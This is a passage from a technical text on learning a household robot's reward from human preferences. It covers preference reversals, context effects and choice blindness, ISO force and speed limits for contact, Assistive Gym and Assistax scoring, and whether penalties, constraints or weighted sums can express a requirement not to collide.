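Students playing for points may have little reason to be careful, so Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where customers bet their own money. In one pair, the safe bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, and the long shot a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both had an expected value of 9 chips, worth $2.25. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

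Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They objected that the students in 1971 hadn't known what a point was worth, and that winning several bets might change how people felt about the next one. So they used dollars and paid out on only one randomly drawn task. The effect persisted. Among people who played for real money, 70% of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices, compared with 56% among people who received a flat $7. This percentage also depends on how many people choose the safe bet to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that money makes people less consistent.

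Other researchers used larger sums or made the money more vivid. Braga describes an experiment by Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel in which people shared a pot of 2,000 Swiss francs. They contradicted 45% of their choices of the safe bet, compared with 67% for the same pairs of bets in Grether and Plott's experiment. Reilly put the cash on people's desks at the start so that they would believe it was real, and reversals became somewhat less common but were still frequent.

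A different reply is that preferences settle with experience, so we learn little from people's first answers to an unfamiliar question. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment by Lindman, the prices people gave had moved closer to their choices by the sixth round. Slovic reports that two teams of economists, Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether only with reducing them. In the Swiss experiment, reversals fell after a single round of practice, but the fall was too small to be statistically significant.

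The experience reply therefore covers people who price bets repeatedly and lose money when they contradict themselves. Even for them it is ambiguous, because the losses give them a reason to make their prices match their choices, whether or not they have discovered what they wanted all along. People who answer questions about a household robot rarely get that much practice, and they don't lose money when they contradict themselves.

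### Adding a third option

A context effect is a change in how someone ranks two options, caused by something else in the situation, such as a third option. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but 46% took the Cross pen.

If everyone had a fixed ranking, this could happen only through chance differences between the groups. Anyone who prefers $6 to the Cross pen should still prefer it when an ugly pen is also offered, so adding the ugly pen could lower the share of people choosing the Cross pen but not raise it. The increase of ten percentage points is modest, and most people presumably would have chosen the same thing with or without the ugly pen. Still, an option that almost nobody wanted seems to have made a similar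 but better one more attractive.

The mug robot has an option of this kind in route C, which takes 40 seconds. It is slower than B and has no more clearance, but it has more clearance than A. If people behave as they did with the pens, some of them will switch from A to B when they are also shown C. A weighted reward can't reproduce that switch, because each route's score depends only on its own features.

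The psychologists Shlomi Sher, Craig McKenzie and their colleagues argue that many such shifts are reasonable. People often know little about what they are judging, and the way someone presents a choice gives them information. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate rather than its death rate is probably fairly optimistic about it. The set of options also gives people an idea of what is normal. Someone who has never seen a mug robot can't know whether 26 seconds is slow, but may decide that 26 seconds is acceptable after seeing a route that takes 40.

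Sher and McKenzie tested this idea by asking people to set salaries for two job applicants. Applicant A had better grades and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar programming language, while applicant B had worse grades and had written 70. People who saw both applicants offered B the higher salary, but when each person saw only one, A got the higher salary. It is hard to judge whether 70 programs is a lot without knowing how many applicants usually write. Sher and McKenzie also asked these participants what they thought was typical, and the answers varied greatly with which applicants they had seen. They then gave each participant's estimates as background information to a new participant, who judged only one applicant. The new participants' salaries showed the same reversal, so what the first group had inferred from the applicants they saw was enough to produce it.

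This is good evidence about unfamiliar quantities, and it explains much of the effect of wording, default options and menus. Inferences about what is typical also explain at least part of the effect of adding an option. But the reply is much weaker for the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic told the students every probability and amount and showed them each bet in both tasks, so it's hard to see what more the students could have learned from being asked for a price.

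### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) shows why a designer who gets conflicting answers may not be helped by asking people to explain them. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

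Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in interviews afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some participants explained a swapped choice with reasons that couldn't have applied to their original one. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might, when shown a brunette, say that he had picked her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, and might praise the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out politeness as the explanation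 for participants' silence about the swap, though it might account for some of it.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes the same effect with jam and tea instead of photographs. People tasted or smelled two products, chose one, and were then given the other to sample without being told. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

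The original choices may not have been random, since someone who accepts the wrong photograph might still pick the one they first chose if the experimenter offered the pair again. Choice blindness therefore undermines explanations and after-the-fact approval more than it undermines choices. The information reply doesn't explain it well, because people learn nothing from the swap about the face they first chose. The experience reply fits slightly better, because people who catch one swap become suspicious and look harder for the next. But this vigilance doesn't show that their taste in faces has settled.

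If the mug robot asks "You chose this one, why do you like it?", it tells the person what they chose and invites them to defend it. Offering the two routes again, without saying which one they chose, is a better way to check the preference.

### Five checks for the mug robot

These experiments used bets, pens, faces and jam, so applying their results to a robot is an extrapolation. But the checks are easy to run, because they only require asking about the same routes in different ways. The designer should give the same facts each time, including that the mug is full and hot and how often the robot spills. Otherwise, a person's answer may change only because their beliefs about the routes have changed.

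- **Ask by choice and by rating.** The person chooses between A and B, and on another day rates each route separately. Several pairs are better than one, because anyone can make a single slip.
- **Repeat the question after a delay.** The same choice, in the same words, a week later shows how much answers vary when nothing about the question has changed. The other checks need this figure for comparison.
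- **Reverse the order.** If A came first last time, B comes first now. Weber and Johnson (2009), in *Mindful Judgment and Decision Making*, note that the order of names on a ballot can affect votes enough to decide an election.
- **Add a third trajectory.** Route C makes B look quick. A pass at 0.2 m that takes 17 seconds would make A look moderate, so it is worth trying that one too.
- **Let the person experience the motion.** They stand in the hallway while the robot passes with a mug of lukewarm water, and then choose again.

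When people's answers differ between two versions of a question, changes in both directions need a different response from changes mostly in one. Suppose 20 people answer both versions. If five switch from A to B and six switch from B to A, the change in the question probably doesn't favor either answer. If ten switch from A to B and one switches from B to A, it probably favors B.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Consequence for fixed weights |
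|---|---|---|
| The answers agree throughout | The ranking of these routes is stable | One set of weights can represent it, though other routes may still cause trouble |
| Answers to the same question vary in both directions | The person is nearly indifferent, or isn't paying attention | Fixed weights can work if the designer collects more answers and allows for error |
| Ratings favour A and choices favour B | The way of asking decides the ranking | No single set fits both, so the designer must decide which question matters more and record the decision |
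| The route shown first usually wins | The order is affecting a weak preference | Fixed weights may work if half the questions use each order |
| Adding C moves people from A to B | C has told them what is normal, or the ranking depends on the menu | Tell everyone the usual range of times first, and fit fixed weights only if the shift disappears |
| Answers change after a few passes and then settle | People couldn't imagine the motion beforehand | Fit the weights to the later answers |
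| Answers keep changing from week to week | The preference is still forming, or it depends on something nobody has measured | A fixed set will go out of date or miss a feature |

The conflict between ratings and choices is the hardest to resolve, because neither answer is obviously the true one. Weber and Johnson describe a similar problem for shoppers, who usually compare products before buying and so attend to features that are easy to compare. Afterwards they live with only the product they bought, and their satisfaction depends more on features they can judge without a comparison. A person at home also lives with one route at a time, which is a reason to give ratings more weight if the aim is for people to be content with an ordinary pass. If the person will pick a route from a menu on the robot's screen, choices are closer to the eventual use.

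When two ways of asking give different estimates, the conflict matters much less if the routes are nearly tied than if they are far apart. Suppose one way of asking puts the closeness penalty at 8 per metre and another puts it at 12. At 8, A beats B by 1.2 points, and at 12, B beats A by 1.2 points. A point is worth one second of waiting, so by the person's own account, the wrong route is only as bad as waiting another 1.2 seconds. If the two estimates were 8 and 40, choosing A could be as bad as waiting another 18 seconds, which would be a real problem for the designer.

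Experience isn't always the better guide either. Weber and Johnson report that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them by trial and error. Twenty smooth passes will teach someone how it feels to have the robot 0.4 m away, so their new view of the distance deserves respect, but the experience will probably also make them too relaxed about a spill that happens once in a thousand passes.

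### When the robot helps to form the preference

Letting people live with the robot before asking them shows them what they are getting, but it may also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this is true of any AI system that interacts with people. Such a system helps form the preferences it then measures, so treating them as a fixed target leaves out part of what the system does.

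Kanwal and Tran describe this with a simple model of the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. At each step, all three depend on their current values, on what the system does, and on how its designers have arranged the interaction, such as which options it shows and how it asks for feedback. The standard approach assumes that the interaction doesn't affect the reward, whereas this model lets it change the person's preferences. A robot that passes at 0.4 m every morning may therefore be changing the closeness penalty it is trying to estimate.

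Kanwal and Tran think a system can't avoid influencing people, so they would let it pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it changes that person. One limit is on how much it sets someone's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values. Another requires that people still endorse what happened when they look back with the preferences they ended up with. The second limit isn't enough by itself, because someone worn down by months of close passes may sincerely say they are fine, so they also want bounds on manipulation.

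Their paper gives an argument with a mathematical sketch and reports no experiment. Its model centres on a preference state that can't be observed directly, so a designer can't use it to find out whether the mug robot is shifting anyone's preferences, or how fast. The model also doesn't specify how much influence to allow.

The five checks can't show by themselves why a preference changed. Suppose a person wants a metre of room in the first week and accepts 0.4 m after three months. They may have learned that the robot is steady, or they may have given up complaining. Either way, the final answer is the same, and a robot fitted to it will keep passing at 0.4 m. A designer can at least keep the first week's answers and have the robot pass a metre away for a while before asking again. If the person is glad of the extra room, the weights fitted to the earlier answers were probably closer to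 what they want.

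## Writing down a functional preference such as not colliding

A functional preference such as "do not collide" is easier to state than a preference about speed or clearance. Someone's willingness to wait six seconds for more room may depend on how a designer asks, but their wish not to be hit by the robot probably doesn't. The designer still has to turn "do not collide" into numbers that a robot can use, and people agree much less about those numbers.

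### Why "do not collide" is clearer than most preferences

If two passes down the hallway are identical except that the robot hits the person's arm in one, nearly everyone prefers the pass without the collision. People don't agree this widely about routes A and B, because each route is better in one respect and people differ in how much they value seconds and metres.

Care robots have to touch people, but people still agree that these robots shouldn't collide with them if "collision" means contact that the task doesn't need. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates robots that scratch a person's itch, wash them in bed, feed them, dress them, help them drink and lift their arm. The scratching robot earns reward for pressing near the itch with less than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, so a robot that avoided all contact would fail. But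 the person still doesn't want the robot's elbow pressing into their ribs. The designer then has to list, for each task, where the robot may touch the person and how hard, and people may well disagree about the force.

A collision is also easy to detect because it leaves a physical trace, such as a force on a bumper or a jump in a motor's current. A designer can therefore count collisions without asking anyone, whereas no sensor on the robot directly measures whether a person felt crowded.

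Suppose the robot has to push through a curtain to reach the balcony. Its bumper registers contact with a curtain just as it does with a leg, so a rule against all contact would keep the robot indoors. A rule that exempts curtains would let the robot push through a curtain even when a child is behind it. People mostly care about harm, but the bumper measures contact, so someone has to decide which contacts count as collisions. Limiting the contact force helps because a curtain, unlike a child, gives way under a light push.

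The ranking should also depend little on the wording of the question. In the experiments on bets, each option had an advantage that the question could make more prominent, whereas a pass with a collision has no advantage over the same pass without one. This expectation comes from reasoning, not from an experiment.

A preference for not colliding doesn't settle what the robot should do when every option includes some harm. If the person steps backwards into the robot's path, the robot can brake and throw coffee over their back, or swerve and hit the dog. People then have to judge whether a scald is worse than a bruised dog, and their answer may again depend on how the question is worded.

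Finally, a robot should avoid hitting people in almost every task, whether it is carrying coffee, folding laundry or vacuuming. Erickson and colleagues could therefore write one set of penalties for force, speed and spills, and switch each penalty on or off for each of their six tasks.

Avoiding collisions isn't enough, though. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that engineers could trivially satisfy the usual safety standards by keeping the robot switched off. Similarly, a mug robot that never leaves the kitchen hits nobody, but it fails the functional preference because it doesn't deliver the coffee. Standing still doesn't rule out a collision either, since someone can run into a parked robot. The requirement therefore has to include the delivery, and the designer has to decide which collisions count against the robot.

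### How much risk people accept

A robot that moves among people will always have some chance of hitting someone. Zanella and colleagues ask whether a system with a small chance of causing harm can count as safe. Under the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a robot is safe if its risks are "reduced to an acceptable level", so someone has to choose that level.

Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, studied how people trade time against risk. They asked 82 people, mostly engineering students in their twenties, to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person chose nine times among paths of 5, 10 and 20 minutes to the milk. Shorter paths carried a greater risk that sick shoppers would cough on the participant. The choices differed in the number of sick people, how sick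 they were and the chance of a cough.

Participants scored an average of 0.60 on a scale from 0 (always taking the slowest and safest path) to 1 (always taking the fastest and riskiest), and individual scores covered the whole range. When Suresh and colleagues asked what had influenced their choices, participants gave risk an average weight of 59% and time 41%. These weights also ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

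Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to take risks, with items such as "I enjoy taking risks in most aspects of my life". Their scores had no significant relation to the paths they chose (p = 0.936). UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, a press summary of the study, reports that people "consistently underestimated" their willingness to take risks. The paper doesn't support that, because the average questionnaire and choice scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.544), and some people overestimated their willingness while others underestimated it.

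The study makes it doubtful that one level of risk would suit everyone in a household, or that a personality questionnaire would find the right level for each person. It doesn't establish what chance of collision a designer should accept, since the danger came from other shoppers and the shopping was imaginary.

Suresh and colleagues also compared three models of how people treat risk. The simplest multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, which is also how a weighted reward treats a collision. No participant followed this model in all nine choices. Prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and to feel losses more than gains, fitted best. But the comparison favored prospect theory, which got credit for matching any of three patterns of choice while the simple model got credit for only one, so prospect theory couldn't have done worse than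 the simple model. The simple model's poor fit is still a reason for caution when inferring a collision penalty from people's choices.

### How much force a robot may use

Factories already allow some collisions. According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, requires engineers either to prevent collisions or to keep their force and pressure below limits for each part of the body. In 2025 ISO moved these limits into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that ISO had kept the same limits. The annex that lists them is not itself binding, but the binding text refers to it and requires engineers to measure contact forces and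 pressures.

The limits are based on pain. According to Zanella and colleagues, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it started to hurt. ISO also drew on earlier German recommendations about forces that carry a low risk of minor injury.

A robot can't control the force of a collision directly, because the force depends on how fast it was moving when it hit. Zanella and colleagues show how to convert a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the flesh. On impact the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the spring holds all the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost. Conservation of momentum gives this energy as ½μv², where v is the speed of impact and μ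 combines the two masses:

μ = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

Suppose the mug robot has stopped and is swinging its arm to hand over the coffee. The moving parts weigh 9 kg and the full mug 0.5 kg. ISO approximates the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which is 5 kg here. The table applies the formula to force limits, stiffnesses and body masses that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists from the specification.

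| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed for a 5 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.42 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.70 m/s |

These force limits are for slow, sustained contact. For a blow to the chest that lasts less than half a second, ISO allows twice the force, so the permitted speed doubles. If the person can't recoil because their head is against a wall, the calculation should use an infinite body mass, and the speed limit for the face falls to 0.11 m/s. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO doesn't include this trapped case in its formula.

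The safe force also depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. The force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre. A rounded arm spreads the force over more skin and could safely push harder, while the rim of a mug might concentrate it on less. Similarly, ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because the same arm can be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife.

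*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes recent work that builds force limits into a robot's controller, and cautions that the resulting guarantees hold only if the models of contact and injury are accurate. They may not hold for the mug robot, because the pain thresholds come from healthy adults and may be too high for a toddler or a frail grandparent. A force limit also doesn't protect people from being burned by hot coffee.

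The industrial standard doesn't formally apply to this robot. ISO (2025) excludes household products, healthcare and service robots used around the public, as well as the hazards of a robot arm moving around on a mobile base. A separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), covers mobile servant robots and is closer to the example. ISO lists its replacement, which covers service robots in general, as a final draft awaiting approval. The industrial limits are therefore a reasonable starting point for a home robot, but meeting them doesn't certify the robot.

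### How much room it should leave

A rule such as "never closer than half a metre" can give the robot enough room to stop, or it can keep the person comfortable. The designer should work out a distance for each purpose.

Stopping distance is mostly a matter of physics. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO's formula for a protective distance, which is now binding for factories that rely on keeping people and robots apart, accounts for the robot's reaction time and the person's speed. A simplified version works for the hallway. If the robot travels at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds to detect that someone has turned towards it and another 0.2 seconds to stop, it covers 0.2 m before stopping. A person walking at 1.2 m/s covers 0.6 m in the same time, so the two need 0.8 m between them. Route A, at 0.4 m, leaves too little room if the person turns towards the robot, while route B leaves enough.

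If the mug is full, stopping in 0.2 seconds tilts the surface of the coffee by about 14 degrees, which would spill it. Braking over a full second takes nearly 2 m, more than either route provides. The robot would have to drive more slowly, carry less coffee, or accept some risk of a spill or a bump.

Comfortable distance can't be calculated this way. A person may step back from a robot that could easily have stopped, or stand happily beside one that couldn't. People in the same home may also want different distances, and their views may change as they get used to the robot. Comfortable distance is a preference about manner, so the checks from the previous section apply to it. If the designer merges it with the braking distance into one rule, a person who says they don't mind the robot coming closer may unknowingly remove the margin it needs for braking.

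### How Assistive Gym and Assistax score contact

In Assistive Gym the robot receives a reward for progress on the task, minus a weighted sum of costs for ignoring the person's preferences. The weights include:

| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth too fast | 1.0 |
| Moving the robot's hand fast | 0.25 |
| Pressing with more than 10 N near the target | 0.05 |
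| Pressing anywhere else on the body | 0.01 |

These weights determine how knocks, spills and progress on the task trade off against each other, and enough progress can outweigh any knock or spill. They don't imply that a spill is 100 times as bad as a knock on the head, because the penalties are measured in different units. Erickson and colleagues evidently didn't rely on the weights alone, since they also limited the strength of the robot's motors to make the robot less likely to learn to use high forces. That limit applies however much reward the robot could gain by pushing harder.

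*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two parts of the score more clearly. It is a faster set of simulations modelled on Assistive Gym, with five tasks: scratching, tooth brushing, feeding, washing in bed and lifting an arm. The simulated person is a second learning agent, which can help by raising an arm or moving its head. One part of the score measures progress on the task, such as how many of 52 points on the arm the robot has washed. The other covers three preferences about how the robot does the task: how hard it presses, how fast it moves, and how often it breaks contact and touches the person again, which feels like poking.

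Each simulated person has a preferred range for force and for speed. The robot scores 1 inside the range, and outside it the score falls along a bell curve centred on the middle of the range. With the default force range of 1.5 to 3.5 N, a press of 3 N scores 1, one of 4.5 N scores 0.14, and one of 10 N scores almost 0. Each preference has a weight that represents how much the person cares about it. Each new touch after the first adds a small penalty.

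Force is also part of the task score. The scratching task rewards a force of 3 N, on the assumption that a scratch needs some pressure, but some of the simulated people prefer 1 to 2 N. Such a person's score for force is only about 0.01 at 3 N but rises to 1 at 2 N, where the force part of the scratching score is still 93% of its maximum. A small compromise therefore satisfies the preference and nearly satisfies the task, but the designers had to decide how hard a proper scratch is before they could separate the two.

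Keeping the scores separate helped Hinckeldey and colleagues diagnose a failure in one of their tests. They trained a robot with only five simulated people, chosen because they cared most about speed, and then tested it with 625 others. It did markedly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it failed to adapt to their preferences. From the total score alone, they couldn't have told whether this was the cause or the robot had become worse at scratching. The gap shrank when they trained the robot with more people or picked the people at random. The designers gave the simulated people different preferences but the same task, so the test doesn't show that real people vary in the same way.

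For training, however, Assistax adds the scores together. Hinckeldey and colleagues say preferences make up 40 to 50% of the highest possible total. Their table of maximum scores implies 50% for scratching and washing but only 29% for the other three tasks. In feeding, for example, the maximum is 4,700 points for the task and 1,880 for preferences.

The sum is a poor model of safety in either case. The score for force can't fall below zero, so a robot loses practically no more reward for pressing with 50 N than with 10 N. This does little harm in a benchmark for testing whether robots adapt to new partners, but a real care robot would need a separate limit on force.

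### A penalty, a hard constraint or a strict priority

Suppose the designer has decided which contacts count as collisions and can estimate the chance of a collision on each route. There are three common ways to turn "do not collide" into a rule for choosing a route.

A **penalty weight** makes collisions another feature in the weighted sum. The robot earns points for doing the task and loses W points for each collision. If the probability of a collision is p, the expected loss is W × p. This is the usual form in reinforcement learning, including in published reward functions for driving.

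A **hard constraint** limits collisions separately instead of giving them a weight in the reward. The robot maximises its task reward only among policies whose expected number of collisions stays below a limit d.

Under a **strict priority**, the robot always takes the option with the lowest chance of a collision and uses the task reward only to break ties.

The penalty rule and the limit rule differ even in simple cases. Suppose the robot can take a short cut or a longer route where a collision is impossible, and each second saved is worth 1 point. The penalty rule subtracts 10,000 points for a collision, and the limit rule allows a collision probability of at most 0.0005 per trip.

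| Short cut | Penalty of 10,000 | Limit of 0.0005 | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 5 s, collision chance 0.001 | 5 − 10 = −5, reject | Reject | Reject |
| Saves 60 s, collision chance 0.001 | 60 − 10 = 50, accept | Reject | Reject |
| Saves 20 s, collision chance 0.0004 | 20 − 4 = 16, accept | Accept | Reject |

Under the penalty, the robot takes the risky short cut when it saves a minute but not when it saves 5 seconds, although the person in the way faces the same danger. The constraint rules out the short cut in both cases.

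The robot would also reject the short cut in the second row if the penalty were above 60,000. In a bigger house, where the same risk saved ten minutes, the penalty would have to be above 600,000. The weight needed to enforce a fixed limit therefore depends on the surroundings, so a weight tuned in one home may not work in another.

Raising the penalty also changes the result in the third row. The limit permits that route, but any penalty above 50,000 rules it out. No penalty can be both above 60,000 and below 50,000, so none matches the constraint in all three cases.

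### Why no finite weight gives a strict priority

A large enough penalty would be equivalent to a strict priority if the robot knew exactly what was going to happen. Each route would then either include a collision or not, and if no route could save more than 600 seconds, a penalty of 601 would always outweigh the time saved.

When outcomes are uncertain, a weighted reward can rank routes differently from a strict priority on avoiding collisions, however large the collision penalty W. Suppose a second saved is worth 1 point, and the riskier of two routes is one second faster but raises the probability of a collision by less than 1/W. The extra risk lowers the expected reward by less than 1 point, so the weighted reward favors the riskier route, while the strict priority favors the safer one. Raising W only shrinks the difference in risk at which the two rules give different rankings. With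 a penalty of a billion points, the rankings still differ when the riskier route adds half a chance in a billion of a collision.

A large enough weight exists if the robot only chooses from a fixed list of routes with known probabilities. The designer divides the largest possible saving by the smallest difference in risk and sets the weight above the result. But a home robot constantly encounters new arrangements of people and furniture, so nobody can say in advance how small the smallest difference in risk will be.

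Few people would want a robot to give avoiding collisions strict priority. It would take an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of brushing someone's sleeve, and it would never deliver coffee if staying in the kitchen were safest. The argument is a better reason to distrust "just make the penalty huge" than to adopt a strict priority.

### What a constraint costs

A constraint needs a limit, and even a small probability of collision adds up over many trips. If the mug robot makes ten trips a day at exactly the limit of 0.0005, it will hit someone about 1.8 times a year on average. That may be tolerable if it nudges someone at walking pace with an empty mug, but not if it scalds them. The limit is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below 0.0005, an engineer would need about 6,000 trips in a row without a collision.

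It matters whether the limit applies to each trip or to an average. The usual mathematical form limits the expected number of collisions under the whole policy. A robot could satisfy this limit by taking the 0.001 short cut on slightly fewer than half of its trips and the long way round on the rest. Its average would be below 0.0005, but a person it met in the short cut would face twice the permitted risk. A limit on each trip would prevent the robot from taking the short cut at all.

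Sometimes the constraint rules out every action. If a child runs into the hallway, every option, including braking, may have a collision probability above 0.0005. The designer therefore has to add a rule for this case, such as minimising the expected injury. Applying that rule means comparing scalds with bruises, and a weighted sum may be the practical way to do it.

A constraint also ignores how much the robot could gain by violating it. It rules out a shortcut with a 0.0006 chance of collision whether the robot would save five seconds delivering a coffee or ten minutes delivering an inhaler to someone who can't breathe. A penalty takes this difference into account if the reward reflects how much the inhaler matters. With a constraint, the designer has to foresee the emergency and write a different limit for it.

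Below the limit, the robot treats all collision risks alike. It would accept a collision probability of 0.0004 to save one second, even if another route had no risk. Adding a collision penalty to the constraint solves this problem. With a penalty of 10,000 as well as the limit, the robot would take the riskier route only if it saved more than 4 seconds.

The case for a constraint is strongest when one person gets the benefit and another bears the risk. The mug robot might hurry past a visitor to bring its owner a coffee. With a collision penalty of 10,000, saving the owner a minute can outweigh the visitor's added risk of being hit, even though the visitor never agreed to it. A constraint limits that risk no matter how impatient the owner is.

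For the mug robot, a reasonable specification would limit the chance of a collision on each trip. It would also limit the arm's speed near people so that any contact stays below the force limits for the nearest part of the body. A penalty would discourage unnecessary risk within those limits. If no action met the limits, the robot would choose the action with the least expected injury, counting a scald as worse than a bump. The owner could adjust how long the robot waits and how much extra room it gives people, but not the limits that protect everyone else in the house.

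## Deciding whether a weighted sum can express the preference

The designer of the mug robot has set limits on collisions and contact force. Within those limits the robot can still pass quickly or slowly, close or wide, quietly or noisily, and the designer hopes to score these choices with a weighted sum of features. But some people's rankings have a structure that no weights on those features can reproduce, however many answers the designer collects, though different features might work. A few well-chosen questions can often reveal such a structure before the designer fits any weights.

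### Complete and transitive rankings

A weighted reward gives each route a single score, so a person's ranking can match the scores only if it is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two routes, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. It is transitive if a person who ranks route P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, also ranks P at least as high as R.

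Sensible habits can break transitivity. Suppose someone takes the faster of two routes if their clearances differ by less than 0.3 m, and the one with more clearance otherwise. Route P takes 20 seconds with 0.6 m of clearance, Q takes 23 seconds with 0.8 m, and R takes 26 seconds with 1.0 m. This person picks P over Q and Q over R, because each pair differs by only 0.2 m. But P and R differ by 0.4 m, so they pick R over P. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because P would have to score higher than Q, Q higher than R, and R higher than P.

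Indifference can cause similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a person may call every neighbouring pair equally good and still strongly prefer the first cup to the last. The same problem arises when a robot passes a millimetre closer on every trip. One repair keeps the scores but assumes the person has a preference only when two scores differ by more than a noticeable amount. Seeing no difference between clearances of 1.000 m and 0.999 m then doesn't imply that the person gives clearance zero weight.

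If the ranking of a finite list of routes is complete and transitive, some set of scores fits it. The designer can give the worst route 1, the next worst 2, and so on. For quantities that vary continuously, such as time and distance, the ranking must also be continuous, because no numerical score can represent a strict priority of one such quantity over another, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. A weighted sum also requires each score to be a sum of separate parts, one for each feature.

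### Preferential independence

Preferential independence means that a person's ranking on some features stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. If someone prefers 20 seconds to 26 when the robot passes at 1 m, they must also prefer 20 seconds when it passes at 0.4 m. In a weighted sum, the points for clearance are the same for both options and cancel out, so clearance can't affect which duration scores higher.

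With three or more features, the condition also covers trade-offs. Suppose noise is a third feature, and a person always prefers faster, wider and quieter passes. They might still wait six seconds for an extra 0.6 m when the robot is loud, but not when it is quiet. The trade-off between time and distance then depends on the noise, so no sum can represent the preference. Debreu later proved that an additive score exists if the ranking is continuous and no trade-off depends on the other features.

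Two features need a different condition, since there is no third feature to hold fixed. Luce and Tukey identified it in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964). Suppose someone prefers 26 seconds at 0.7 m to 20 seconds at 0.4 m, and also prefers 20 seconds at 1.0 m to 14 seconds at 0.7 m. The first preference implies that going from 0.4 to 0.7 m is worth waiting 26 seconds instead of 20. The second implies that going from 0.7 to 1.0 m is worth waiting 20 seconds instead of 14. In any additive score, going from 0.4 to 1.0 m must then be worth waiting 26 seconds instead of 14. If the person nevertheless prefers 14 seconds at 0.4 m to 26 seconds at 1.0 m, no sum can fit their ranking, even if they always like faster and wider passes.

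An additive score can differ from a weighted sum of the raw measurements, because these conditions allow a separate curve for each feature. Increasing clearance from 0.4 to 0.7 m, for example, can be worth more than increasing it from 0.7 to 1.0 m. The designer can still use a weighted sum by making each curve's output the feature. "Metres short of 1 m" is such a feature, since it is zero for any clearance above a metre.

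### When two features interact

Some people like a robot to move fast when it is across the room but find a fast robot alarming at close range. They rank fast and far first, then slow and far, then slow and near, and fast and near last. No sum of a speed score and a distance score gives this order, because fast would have to score higher than slow to rank the two far options correctly and lower than slow to rank the two near ones.

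A third feature, "fast and near", solves the problem. The weights below give the right order.

| Pass | Fast: 1 | Near: −2 | Fast and near: −3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow, far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, near | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fast, near | 1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

Any penalty above 1 for the combination would put these four passes in the same order. The exact size matters only when the robot has to weigh the passes against something else, such as noise, or against a risk.

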